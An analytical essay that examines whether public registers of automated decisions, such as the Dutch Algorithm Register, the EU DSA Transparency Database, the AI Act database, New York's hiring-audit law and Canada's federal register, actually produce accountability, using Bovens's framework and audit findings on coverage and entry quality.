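# Do public registers of automated decisions produce accountability?

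## What public registers are and what accountability requires

Public registers of automated decisions are published records of how governments and companies use software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Governments publish algorithm registers, which list the algorithmic or artificial intelligence (AI) systems an authority uses. Each entry is a system-level record, meaning that it describes one system but none of the individual decisions the system makes. Online platforms in the European Union publish decision-level records, each of which describes one decision. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation of online intermediaries, requires platforms to file a public entry for nearly every post, product listing or account they restrict, and the European Commission collects these entries in its Transparency Database.

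Supporters of both hope that publication will make officials and companies answer for what their software does. An example of each shows roughly how much information a reader gets.

### A parking fine and a removed post

Amsterdam uses camera cars to check more than 190,000 parking spaces. The public can read how this works in the *Tax enforcement* entry of the Dutch national Algorithm Register, which the city last changed on 13 July 2026. A scan car photographs a number plate, software reads it, and a national parking database shows whether the car has a right to park there. If it doesn't, an employee of the parking company checks photographs of the surroundings for an innocent reason, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light, and an inspector goes to the spot if there is doubt. The municipal tax office then looks up the owner and sends the fine. Amsterdam rates the system as low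 risk and names a misread plate as the main danger. Motorists have six weeks to object through a website where they can see the photographs.

A motorist could learn a good deal from the entry about where a fine came from. But it contains no error rate and no count of fines or successful objections, and its "Considerations" field is blank. In April 2026 the Dutch privacy watchdog estimated that about one in ten scan-car fines in the country is unjustified, roughly 500,000 a year. One cause reported by DutchNews.nl (2026) is unrelated to misread plates: the cameras miss disabled parking permits at the front of the car, and the permits are not automatically linked to number plates. The estimate is national, and Amsterdam's rate could be lower. Still, when the city revised its entry three months later, it left the paragraph on risk essentially unchanged from the September 2025 version (Algorithm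 Register, *Fiscal enforcement*).

A shorter, decision-level example is the DSA Transparency Database's *Statement of reason details* (2026) for one text post on TikTok. It records that TikTok removed the post on 18 May 2026, the day it was posted, and used software both to detect it and to decide to remove it. The removal applies in 29 countries and was based on TikTok's rule against harassment and bullying. Instead of a specific reason, TikTok gives a paragraph of general policy, which welcomes different viewpoints "but not toxicity or trolling". The entry doesn't include the post or indicate which words broke the rule.

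Another entry in the DSA Transparency Database concerns a text post that TikTok removed the same day after someone reported it, this time without automation. The paragraph on toxicity and trolling is identical to the other entry's, and only the closing sentences about detection differ. Readers cannot tell from the explanations how the two posts differed or whether either was harassment.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms must remove personal data before filing, the database does not hold the moderated content, and it omits redress options because they matter only to the person whose content the platform restricted. That person gets a fuller statement of reasons directly from the platform. Similarly, in the parking case, the photographs that could prove a fine wrong are on the objection website, not in the register. In both cases,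 the public record leaves out what an affected person most needs to challenge a decision. It shows the overall use of automation, such as which systems a city runs and on what data, or how often a platform lets software decide alone.

### Accountability and its neighbours

The word "accountability" covers so much that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He proposed a narrow meaning, a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a regulator, a council, a newspaper or an affected person, for instance.

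Several parts of the definition matter for registers. The actor must be obliged, formally or informally, to give an account to a particular forum, and cannot offer whatever account it likes. Consequences must also be possible, even if they don't always follow. Otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only providing information. The term "consequences" is deliberately broader than "sanctions", so it covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress, and audit offices, which usually depend on a parliament to act on their findings.

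Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to a decision. The parking entry is a good example, since it lists a parking company, the national vehicle registry and a municipal tax office as well as the city. A motorist with a wrong fine might reasonably wonder which of them has to answer for it.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a quality that people praise in an official or organisation, while the mechanism is an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A city that publishes a register because it believes in openness may well have the virtue, but whether registers produce accountability is a question about the mechanism.

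Transparency means that outsiders can obtain information about what an organisation does. Bovens regards it as a very important prerequisite for accountability, because a forum needs information before it can question an organisation's conduct. But an authority can be entirely open without anyone in particular examining its information or requiring it to answer questions.

Explanation is narrower. In *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what the record of a decision must preserve, Brandes (2026) adopts a distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. Explaining a decision means describing how it came about, while justifying it means giving reasons to accept it. The parking entry describes well how the decision came about. The TikTok entry gives only half of a justification, because it states a rule but omits the facts that would connect the rule to the post.

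Contestation means challenging a decision or a system through a procedure that can change it. Brandes points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded, but a record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so. People can also contest decisions without using a register, and a successful challenge may correct a decision but leave the system that made it unexamined. A motorist who has never heard of the Algorithm Register can win an objection, and the city can cancel that fine without anyone answering for how the cameras treat disabled drivers in general.

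### Six steps from a decision to a consequence

Bovens's relationship starts once a forum has an account in front of it. A register has to get that far first. If publication is to produce accountability, six steps have to hold:

1. Selection: a law or an authority settles which systems or decisions need an entry. If the systems that most need scrutiny stay off the list, the register lacks completeness, and readers may not know that anything is missing.
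2. Recording: someone writes the entry. The text may be too general to use, or it may lack fidelity, meaning that it does not truly describe what happened.
3. Publication: the entry goes out in a form that people can find and search. An authority can publish late, bury the entry, or drop the very facts a forum would ask about.
4. Reading: someone takes in the entry and understands what it implies. This breaks down when nobody with the skill and a reason to care ever looks.
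5. Challenge: a reader puts a question or an objection to the actor through a procedure that demands an answer. A reader without legal standing, or without an address to write to, gets no further.
6. Consequence: the challenge costs the actor something or makes it change something. Here the failure is an actor that acknowledges the objection and carries on as before.

For the steps to hold, a register needs only a real chance that a bad entry will be read, challenged and lead to consequences, just as Bovens asks only for the possibility of consequences. One journalist who reads one entry may be enough. But strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. Adding ten thousand entries does not give anyone a way to challenge a decision, and a generous right of appeal is of little use against a system that people do not know exists.

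Failures early in the sequence are also harder to see than late ones. People know when their objections go unanswered, but a reader of a false entry may not notice anything wrong. Automated checks do not help much. Brandes altered a truthful synthetic record to misreport a disputed decision as unanimous, and the altered record passed all four of the study's checks. Only evidence from outside the record, such as a log kept by someone else, could expose the change.

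*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) calls registers a supply-driven instrument, because the authority publishes without waiting for anyone to ask. It contrasts this with demand-driven disclosure, in which an authority responds to an information request or a court order. One example is a teacher in Catalonia who asked for the source code of the program that picked examiners for the university entrance exams. The regional government refused, but in 2017 the Catalan commission for access to public information overruled it and ordered disclosure. In that case, a reader with a question and a body with the power to compel an answer were involved before any record became public, whereas an authority that publishes a register doesn't know whether anyone will read it.

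### From two cities to billions of entries

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers, both small, on 28 September 2020. According to The Next Web (2020), Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system for managing the city library's collection. Amsterdam listed three systems: parking control, a tool that analysed reports of problems in public space, and an algorithm that estimated the probability of an illegal holiday rental. Critics soon objected to what the two cities had left out.

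National governments followed. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom introduced a standard format for algorithm records in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024, and that the Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022. The British duty also covers arm's-length bodies that deal directly with the public, according to the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The EU's AI Act adds a database of high-risk AI systems, with a non-public section for uses in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

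The Global Partnership on AI analysed 69 active repositories worldwide in spring 2024 for its *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* project. By November 2024, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena had mapped 83, of which 75 were active. A list qualifies even if it gives little more than each system's name, its purpose and the public body that uses it. The total also includes lists that universities and civil society groups compiled about governments, sometimes without government involvement.

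Decision-level publication came later and grew far faster. The Commission launched the DSA Transparency Database on 25 September 2023 for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and other online platforms had to file from February 2024. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, found 2.8 billion records in it by 20 January 2024, less than four months after the launch. In July 2026 the database's *Search "Statements of reasons"* page, which covers only the previous six months, included about 3.07 billion records.

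### What people expect of a register

The people who build and study registers do not agree on whom they are for, and the answer changes what would count as success.

Amsterdam's deputy mayor Touria Meliani presented the register's 2020 launch as a way to "create as much understanding about algorithms as possible". The stated objective of the Dutch publication standard goes further and includes enabling citizens to monitor and question the government. There is a good argument for aiming registers at citizens, because someone who gets a parking fine has a motive to read the entry and knows things the authority does not, such as that there was a disabled permit in the car. But most people may not look for an entry about parking software, and those who do may not know what to ask.

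Others would write registers for expert watchdogs. Peljto and colleagues cite Kemper and Kolkman, who argue that transparency leads to accountability only if a critical audience can interpret the information and act on it. On this view, it hardly matters whether citizens read the register, as long as regulators, reporters or researchers read it closely. The content of the entries is important, because specialists want test results and data sources that would put off ordinary readers, and a plain-language text written for everyone may satisfy neither group.

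A third expectation is that filling in an entry will discipline civil servants even if few outsiders read it. They have to establish why they use a system, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks, and some may be doing so for the first time. Bovens noticed something similar with school inspections. When Dutch and British inspectors put their reports online, school heads increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public, although there was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports. This discipline can count as accountability even in the narrow sense, because a superior inside the organisation can be a forum. But if the discipline comes from anticipating what outsiders might say, it probably weakens once staff learn that no outsider is reading.

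Some of the aims that Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena list for registers do not involve accountability. Registers can help public bodies learn from one another's systems and avoid paying twice for the same thing, and they can show technology companies what governments want to buy. A register could achieve all of these aims without anyone answering a question about a decision.

The most sceptical position is that registers can make matters worse. Cath and Jansen, whose critique Peljto and colleagues discuss, warn of "ethics theater", visible measures with little substance that create a false sense of oversight. The body that uses a system typically writes its register entry, and no independent party has to verify the text, so the authority controls what outsiders see. Even officials who fill in the form in good faith and learn from it could publish something that reassures the public more than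 it should. How much harm this does depends on whether the register supplements audits, courts and information requests, or whether a government uses it to justify doing without them.

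## Which systems get registered

A system is registered only if someone knows it exists, classifies it as an algorithm or as AI, and judges that its effect on people is large enough to report. A law or policy must also call for an entry, and no exemption can apply. The body that runs the system usually makes most of these judgements, and readers see only the systems that remain.

### Definitions, thresholds and duties

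Amsterdam and Helsinki worked together on their registers but used different criteria for what to include. According to *Transparency for smart cities*, Amsterdam counted software that predicts, decides or advises using data analysis, statistics or self-learning. Helsinki counted machine learning and simpler programs that the public might take for AI.

Whether a register covers all algorithms or only AI matters most for rule-based software. The Netherlands Court of Audit's study of AI in central government, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), treats AI as the subset of algorithms that learn their instructions from data. On that definition, a decision tree that follows the law to decide who qualifies for a benefit is an algorithm but not AI. A register of AI systems can leave out the decision tree, even though a mistake in it could leave a household without its income.

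The EU's AI Act has a similar boundary problem. In February 2025 the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on what the Act means by AI. Peljto and colleagues report that the guidelines treat expert systems, which apply rules written by people, as AI but exclude linear and logistic regression. Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate a probability from facts about a person, so an authority could plausibly use it to score people for fraud risk. The Commission concedes that no exhaustive list of what the definition covers or excludes is possible.

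A very broad definition covers trivial operations. Martha Norrick, New York City's chief analytics officer, pointed out in a webinar that sorting a spreadsheet by a column is an algorithm, and did not want city staff to have to disclose it every time (Wray, 2022, *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency*). Authorities therefore add a threshold. New York's first list, published in 2020, covered "high priority" tools, meaning those built with AI or machine learning and those that collect or analyse personally identifying information. Dutch policy called for all "impactful" AI systems in central government to be in the national register by the end of 2025. Dutch officials have little statutory guidance on applying such terms. According to *Netherlands* (2026), no national act defines an automated administrative decision, and the many policy documents on the subject use different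 definitions and categories.

Most governments either keep no list of their AI uses or let agencies choose whether to report them. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Three of them had a mandatory list of uses, and ten more had lists to which agencies could contribute voluntarily.

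### What the first two cities left out

The first two city registers, Amsterdam's and Helsinki's, listed systems that few people would object to. Amsterdam's included parking checks. Helsinki's included chatbots that recommended library books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking, according to *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020).

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers within weeks. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, he described their ordinariness as a strength, because they presented AI as a utility and placed it under rules that cities already knew how to apply. Each city could add services later, other cities could join, and all of them could learn from one another which systems work and which mistakes to avoid. Floridi thought that trust required accountability as well as publication, that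 feedback should have "real teeth", and that residents should help design services before a city adopts them. But the essay also makes a much stronger claim: "It does not matter whether anyone actually will check the registers." On this view, officials will choose more carefully simply because they know that someone may be watching.

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had both done fieldwork on Dutch digital government, replied a year later in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They found nothing in the voluntary registers about welfare or law enforcement, the areas where automation had done the most damage in the Netherlands. A coalition of activists had persuaded a court that a national system for detecting welfare fraud violated privacy law and human rights standards. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands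 of families of fraud. Cath and Jansen thought it unlikely that a government so secretive about its fraud detection would have registered such a system, and they doubted that the most sensitive uses would ever be added.

Cath and Jansen also showed that entries could mislead by being too narrow. The parking entry described the city's scan cars, but commercial operators ran scanning vehicles in Amsterdam too. Another entry covered a camera system that monitored crowds, but the register didn't mention that the police were testing facial recognition in the same locations. In 2021 the city dropped two entries from the register's homepage, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why. One was for a system that used people's gait to check whether they kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic.

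These omissions are a serious problem for Floridi's argument about being watched. The prospect of someone reading about a system can discipline officials only if they expect it to be listed, and in a voluntary register the most embarrassing systems are the easiest to leave off. The criticism is less fair to Amsterdam, because some of the missing systems were not the city's to register. The welfare-fraud system belonged to the national government, and the facial recognition trials belonged to the police. But that distinction probably matters little to someone walking past the cameras, and a reader could easily have mistaken the register for a list of all the systems in use in the city.

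Amsterdam later added more sensitive systems. Wray reported in December 2022 that its register had seven entries, including one on a personalised approach to reducing serious crime and another on the early detection of poverty. Cath and Jansen were therefore at least partly too pessimistic about this. Helsinki also had seven entries by then, still mostly chatbots and library services. On 1 January 2025 Amsterdam merged its register into the national one, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The merger helps with divided responsibility, since national agencies can publish in the same place as the city. Private operators, such as those running the commercial scan cars, are still outside it.

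### Looking for unlisted systems

When Amsterdam started its register, the city's head of public technology, Aik van Eemeren, promised that it would ultimately include all of Amsterdam's algorithms, according to SF Magazine's *Opening a Window on Government AI*. Two years later, when the register had seven entries online, the city's data ethicist, Douwe Schmidt, told a webinar that "there are a lot of hidden algorithms in the city", by which he meant places where software in effect makes a decision by applying a coded rule. Filling the register was harder than building it because staff had to find the old systems, work out what they did and explain them in plain language. Schmidt said this took a lot of people's time.

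Purchased software makes AI systems harder to identify. Of the 287 AI systems that Dutch central government bodies told the Court of Audit they were using or testing, 83 came from outside suppliers. One body worried that ordinary IT products increasingly contain AI, so an organisation can acquire it without knowing. Some bodies could not say for certain whether they were using a type of system that the AI Act was about to ban.

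Suppliers can also prevent an authority from disclosing what it does know. In Washington, D.C., the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, identified at least 29 automated decision systems across more than 20 agencies, including tools that screened housing applicants and informed the sentencing of juveniles. Wray reports that the center could not complete the list because many agencies refused to share information that companies claimed as trade secrets.

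The search for systems to register is probably weakest in local government, which has most of the Netherlands' public-sector AI. The Dutch privacy watchdog's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) presents survey results showing that municipal organisations have limited oversight of their own AI systems. Council members doubted that they knew enough about AI to supervise it, and the few local audit bodies that had looked into it had done so only sporadically. A town in that position can publish an honest register that omits most of its systems.

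### How much the registers cover

Measuring how complete a register is requires a separate count of the systems that exist, and such counts are rare. According to Digital Government, the Dutch national register had more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations by April 2026, an average of fewer than three each. By mid-2026 Das and Guha found 1,507 records in it, and the interior ministry was aiming for 1,600 within the year. These figures show that the register is growing, but not how many systems are missing from it.

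The best available figures are from 2024. The Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations to list every AI system they were using, were testing, or had tested in the previous five years. They reported 433 systems, of which 22 (5%) were in the Algorithm Register.

That percentage makes the register look somewhat worse than it was. Of the 433 systems, 141 had ended and 167 were still experiments. Only 120 were definitely in use, and not all of those had to be registered. On the most favourable assumption, that all 22 registered systems were among the 120, the register covered 18% of systems in use.

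But the count of 433 was probably too low. The organisations compiled it themselves, and the auditors did not check whether it was complete or correct. It left out military and national security systems, as well as civil servants' personal use of tools such as ChatGPT. A system an organisation had forgotten about would be missing from both the register and the audit.

The register has grown a lot since then, so the 5% estimate is out of date. But in August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that progress with registration was insufficient and that this left high-risk uses without adequate oversight, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025). In 2024, a study by Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing.

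Central departments in the United Kingdom have had to publish records since 2024, but Das and Guha found only 133 British records in mid-2026. They compared these with 135 British records in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of cases of AI in government, and could confirm only six systems in both. Some of this gap may come from the method, which could easily miss a match when the lists used different names for a system. The European collection also contains many pilots and may include public bodies that the British duty does not cover. Still, the same method confirmed 48 of the collection's 65 Norwegian records in Norway's own list, so a much larger overlap is possible. The British result is weak evidence that a legal or administrative duty does not by itself produce a full register.

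The US federal inventory is much larger, with 3,611 records in mid-2026, but it has a different weakness. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. This finding concerns the quality of the lists rather than the share of systems they cover, but an agency that struggles to describe the systems it has found has probably missed others.

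### Registration under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes registration a legal duty, but only for systems that count as high-risk. Annex III lists the main areas where this applies, including hiring, education, access to public benefits, policing and migration. Article 71 requires the European Commission to work with the member states to set up and maintain a database of these systems, and Article 49 sets out who has to register.

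Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a developer that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, called the provider, must first register itself and the system. A public authority that uses the system must then register that use. Private companies have no such duty, so a bank that buys a hiring tool, for example, does not appear in the database as its user.

*Article 49, EU AI Act* places systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a restricted section open only to the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities. Providers' entries there omit the description of the system's data and operating logic, and authorities' entries omit the summary of how the system might affect fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go on national lists instead.

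Cath and Jansen objected that policing was missing from the city registers, and the Act keeps most of it out of public view. A reasonable argument for this is that a detailed description of how the police select suspects might help people evade them. Unlike Amsterdam's first register, the restricted section also gives a regulator information it can use, and a regulator can be a forum in Bovens's sense. But journalists and affected people cannot use the section to find a system the regulator has overlooked, and the regulator gets less information about a police system than the public gets about a recruitment tool.

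An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It came into force six days before the original date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reason: technical standards and national supervision were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A welfare office could therefore use an older high-risk system for years before the Act's main requirements apply to it.

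From August 2026, providers formally have to register high-risk systems, but the rules that identify those systems do not apply until December 2027. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk. The duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5, so it "formally remains applicable", according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. Few providers are likely to register before December 2027, and regulators are unlikely to punish them for waiting.

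A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it works in an Annex III area, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The original Act made such providers register anyway, so that outsiders could see who had exempted themselves. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus, in November 2025, would have abolished this requirement. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists a change to the registration duty among the final law's key amendments, but the law appears to have kept some form of entry for these providers. Without an entry, there would be no public record of a wrongly exempted system.

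Dutch experience suggests that wrong or at least inconsistent classifications will be common. In 2024, central government bodies were using or testing 287 systems, of which they had classed 155 as minimal risk and 30 as high risk. Three bodies had software that compares fingerprints, and one classed it as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. The Court of Audit notes that this may not be an error, because the Act classifies systems by their use and the three bodies may have used theirs differently. But the Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, said in its English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), that "there's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk", since the stricter requirements then don't apply.

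### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. The law, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends people for jobs. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must put a summary on its website and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). There is no central register, so anyone who wants an overview has to search employers' websites one by one.

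The definition is easy for employers to avoid. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can therefore buy scoring software, tell recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several, and conclude that the law does not apply. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight the recruiters give the score. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered" and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the first six months.

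In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures, as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Some of the more than 90% of employers that published no audit may have been complying with the law, either because they did not use hiring software or because they used it in a way that put them outside the definition. An employer doesn't have to publish its reasons for thinking it is exempt, so outsiders cannot tell from a missing audit whether it broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They suggest that employers with bad numbers may have decided that the law did not cover them, which could explain why nearly all the published audits had reassuring results. If so, the published audits cover a biased sample of the tools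 in use.

A regulator with the power to demand documents could tell these cases apart. In New York City that job belongs to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in the law's first two years. Part of the problem was practical, since most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. But candidates also have to know that a tool was involved before they can complain, and they usually won't if the employer has posted no audit and sent no notice.

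## What register entries say and how they change

What the public learns about a registered system depends on a form. A ministry or a network of cities chooses the questions, and the body that runs the system answers them. Both can change their text later, sometimes without any record of the change.

### A benefit application in The Hague

Self-employed people in The Hague who can't live on what they earn can apply for a benefit called Bbz. Software checks their applications. The Algorithm Register describes this software in the entry *Application for benefits assistance Bbz maintenance*, which was last changed on 5 July 2024.

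According to the entry's short description, the algorithm uses the fields of the application form to check whether someone is eligible, and the largest Dutch municipalities use it. The publication category is "Impactful algorithms", the status is "In use", and the stated goal is to standardise applications to ensure quality. "Begin date" and "Impact assessment" are both marked "Field not filled in". The entry gives an email address for questions. Under "Human intervention", the city states that it makes no automatic decision based on the algorithm.

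Suppose the city rejects a florist's application. The florist can learn from the entry that software compared the form with the eligibility rules, so a mistake on the form could have caused the rejection. The florist can also look up the rules, which come from the Participation Act, the Dutch law on social assistance. This is useful to know before filing an objection. But because the entry describes the system as a whole, it doesn't show which rule the application failed. The entry's assurance that the software doesn't decide also doesn't show how often staff depart from its result. If they almost never do, the human check may add little.

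The Hague filled in the "Considerations" field but answered a different question, so a count of blank fields would not reveal the problem. MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), the Dutch interior ministry's guide to completing entries, instructs officials to weigh the algorithm's advantages and disadvantages in this field, name the alternatives they considered and explain why its use is justified. The Hague instead wrote that the algorithm concerns residents who apply for the benefit, that the city communicates the outcome, and that the Act makes the decision rules mandatory.

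The ministry uses a parking scan car as its example for the same field. In its model answer, it justifies the higher chance of a wrong fine on the grounds that a scan car checks more cars than a person could in the same time, and it adds that motorists can always object. Amsterdam left this field blank in its parking entry. If the city had adapted the ministry's example, motorists would have known that it accepted more wrong fines to check cars faster.

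Other officials have disclosed much more on the same form. The Algorithm Register's entry for the Maatwerkscan, which estimates the risk that someone will need social assistance after their unemployment benefit ends, lists eight pieces of personal data, including age, household composition and any earlier social assistance. A claimant can check whether the agency has these right. Another entry covers a risk model for applications to a wage-subsidy scheme. It states that applicants picked for a check wait longer and have to prove their figures from their records, and that some incorrect applications go undetected because the model does not include every risk.

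### What the forms leave out

No law requires Dutch authorities to fill in the form, so MinBZK considers no field truly mandatory. But the website will not publish an entry without a few basics, such as a name, a short description, a status and a contact address. It shows some other fields even when they are empty, including human intervention, risk management and impact assessments. It hides the rest when they are empty, including the field where an authority can explain why it did not carry out an impact assessment. The florist can therefore see that The Hague named no assessment, but cannot see that the form had a field for explaining why.

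When authorities name an assessment, it usually concerns privacy. On one page of the Algorithm Register's list, ten consecutive entries describe checks connected with social assistance, nearly all by a foundation that matches data for municipalities. All ten entries list a data protection impact assessment. Assessments of fundamental rights, which would also cover discrimination, are much rarer. According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study found such an assessment in only 5% of Dutch entries.

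Eurocities, a network of European cities, based another template, the *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), on practice in Amsterdam and Helsinki. It groups its fields under headings such as use case, data and oversight. Peljto and colleagues compared a later version with the Dutch standard, and the two differ most on the points that matter to someone who suspects a mistake.

| | Dutch national standard | Eurocities standard |
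|---|---|---|
| Training data | No separate field. One free-text field covers both the data used to build the system and the data it works with | A separate, required field |
| Bias | No separate field. The instructions on risk mention discrimination as an example | An optional field on biases in the data and how the authority compensates for them |
| Human review | A separate field, visible even when empty | A required field |
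| Objection | No field, but a contact address is required | A required field |

Register entries need a separate field for training data because an accurate list of inputs can still leave out the source of a problem. If a fraud model learned from past investigations, and investigators had mostly picked people from certain neighbourhoods, the model could repeat their choices. A claimant would not discover this by checking every item of personal data in the entry.

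For the florist, the lack of an objection field is probably worse. The ministry intends the contact address for questions about an algorithm or the consequences of its results. But a question to a general mailbox doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider a decision, and someone who waits for a reply may miss the deadline for a formal objection.

The Eurocities template is clearly better on paper, but cities join voluntarily, so nobody enforces the required fields, and a city can fill each of them with any prose. Peljto and colleagues also point out that neither template has a place to attach a model card, a structured summary of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. A link to one would help serve both ordinary readers and specialists, since the entry could stay in plain language.

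Peljto and colleagues audited two German platforms that list AI systems. They turned the goals of a proposed German national register into a checklist and applied it to both platforms. The largest gaps were in information about training data and risk assessment. The proposal itself covers risk much better than data. Nine of its 30 fields concern risk, but it calls for only a "basic and concise description" of data.

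### Questions never asked and questions left blank

Das and Guha made a similar comparison worldwide. They collected 8,368 records from 17 national and transnational sources and mapped each source's columns onto 23 common fields. For example, they treated "human review required" and "human intervention" as the same field. The records cover 72 countries, but most of these appear only in collections that international bodies compiled, so the figure is not a count of governments with registers.

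Every source had fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, 15 had one for the type of technology, and 14 had one for a description. Fields that would help someone challenge a system were rare:

- Appeals: the United States only
- Risks: the Netherlands and the United States
- Legal basis: France and the Netherlands
- External evaluation: France and the United States

The count for appeals is probably a little too low. The British *Algorithmic transparency data standard* has a field for appeals, as well as fields for the decisions people take and the training they need. Das and Guha may have missed it because they merged some fields and excluded others. Adding Britain would bring the count to two countries, which is still very few.

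Das and Guha distinguish a structural omission, where the form has no field for something, from a reporting omission, where the field exists but nobody filled it in. The Dutch form's lack of an objection field is a structural omission, which only the ministry can fix. The Hague's empty impact assessment is a reporting omission, and the city could fill it in at any time. Readers are also much more likely to notice a blank field than a missing one. The florist might email the city after seeing "Field not filled in", but nothing on the page would prompt the florist to wonder about a field that isn't there.

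The distinction also affects how to read completion rates. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other source, but agencies filled in only 55% of them on average, the lowest rate in the study. Argentina and Singapore achieved 100%, but with only five and eight fields respectively. A government can reach 100% by asking its officials for little information, and 55% of 21 fields is about 12, more than either country had in total. Completion rates also don't measure quality, since The Hague's "Considerations" would count as an answer.

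Governments show little sign of settling on a common template. Das and Guha measured the similarity of two templates by dividing the number of fields they share by the total number of distinct fields in the two. Templates that governments or other bodies launched within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for those launched further apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

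### Canada's 409 systems

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all of the entries, treating each government algorithm as a combination of software, the bureaucracy around it, and the judgement of the staff who use it. It finds a lot of information about the software and very little about the bureaucracy or the staff's judgement.

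About 86% of the systems are for government employees, which fits the government's stated aim of a more efficient public service. Many of them search documents, draft text or summarise. But the figure doesn't show whom the systems affect. The border agency's SSAName3 tool produces ranked matches and security flags that identify high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains little about how officers review a flag, so a traveller could not find out whether officers may ignore a match or whether it automatically triggers a search.

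The entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Some describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, which at least warns readers that it may not work well. Others suggest that a system is reliable even when its task is error-prone. For example, one entry says that a tool for verifying identity documents from images works "when certain criteria are met", but doesn't say how often it is wrong. Many entries don't mention errors or limitations.

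Many of these omissions seem to arise because the register has no field for the information. The fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's users, capabilities, data sources, results and vendor, but not staff training or error rates. An official could have added such details to the free-text description, but most people filling in a form answer only the questions on it. The study examined only what the register discloses, so it can't show that border officers lack training or follow flags blindly.

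The clearest case of harm to a reader is that the register has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses to process applications for visitor visas and for study and work permits. Chinook has attracted a good deal of criticism. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name, but either way, an applicant who had heard about Chinook in the news and searched for it would find nothing.

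### Three years of the US inventory

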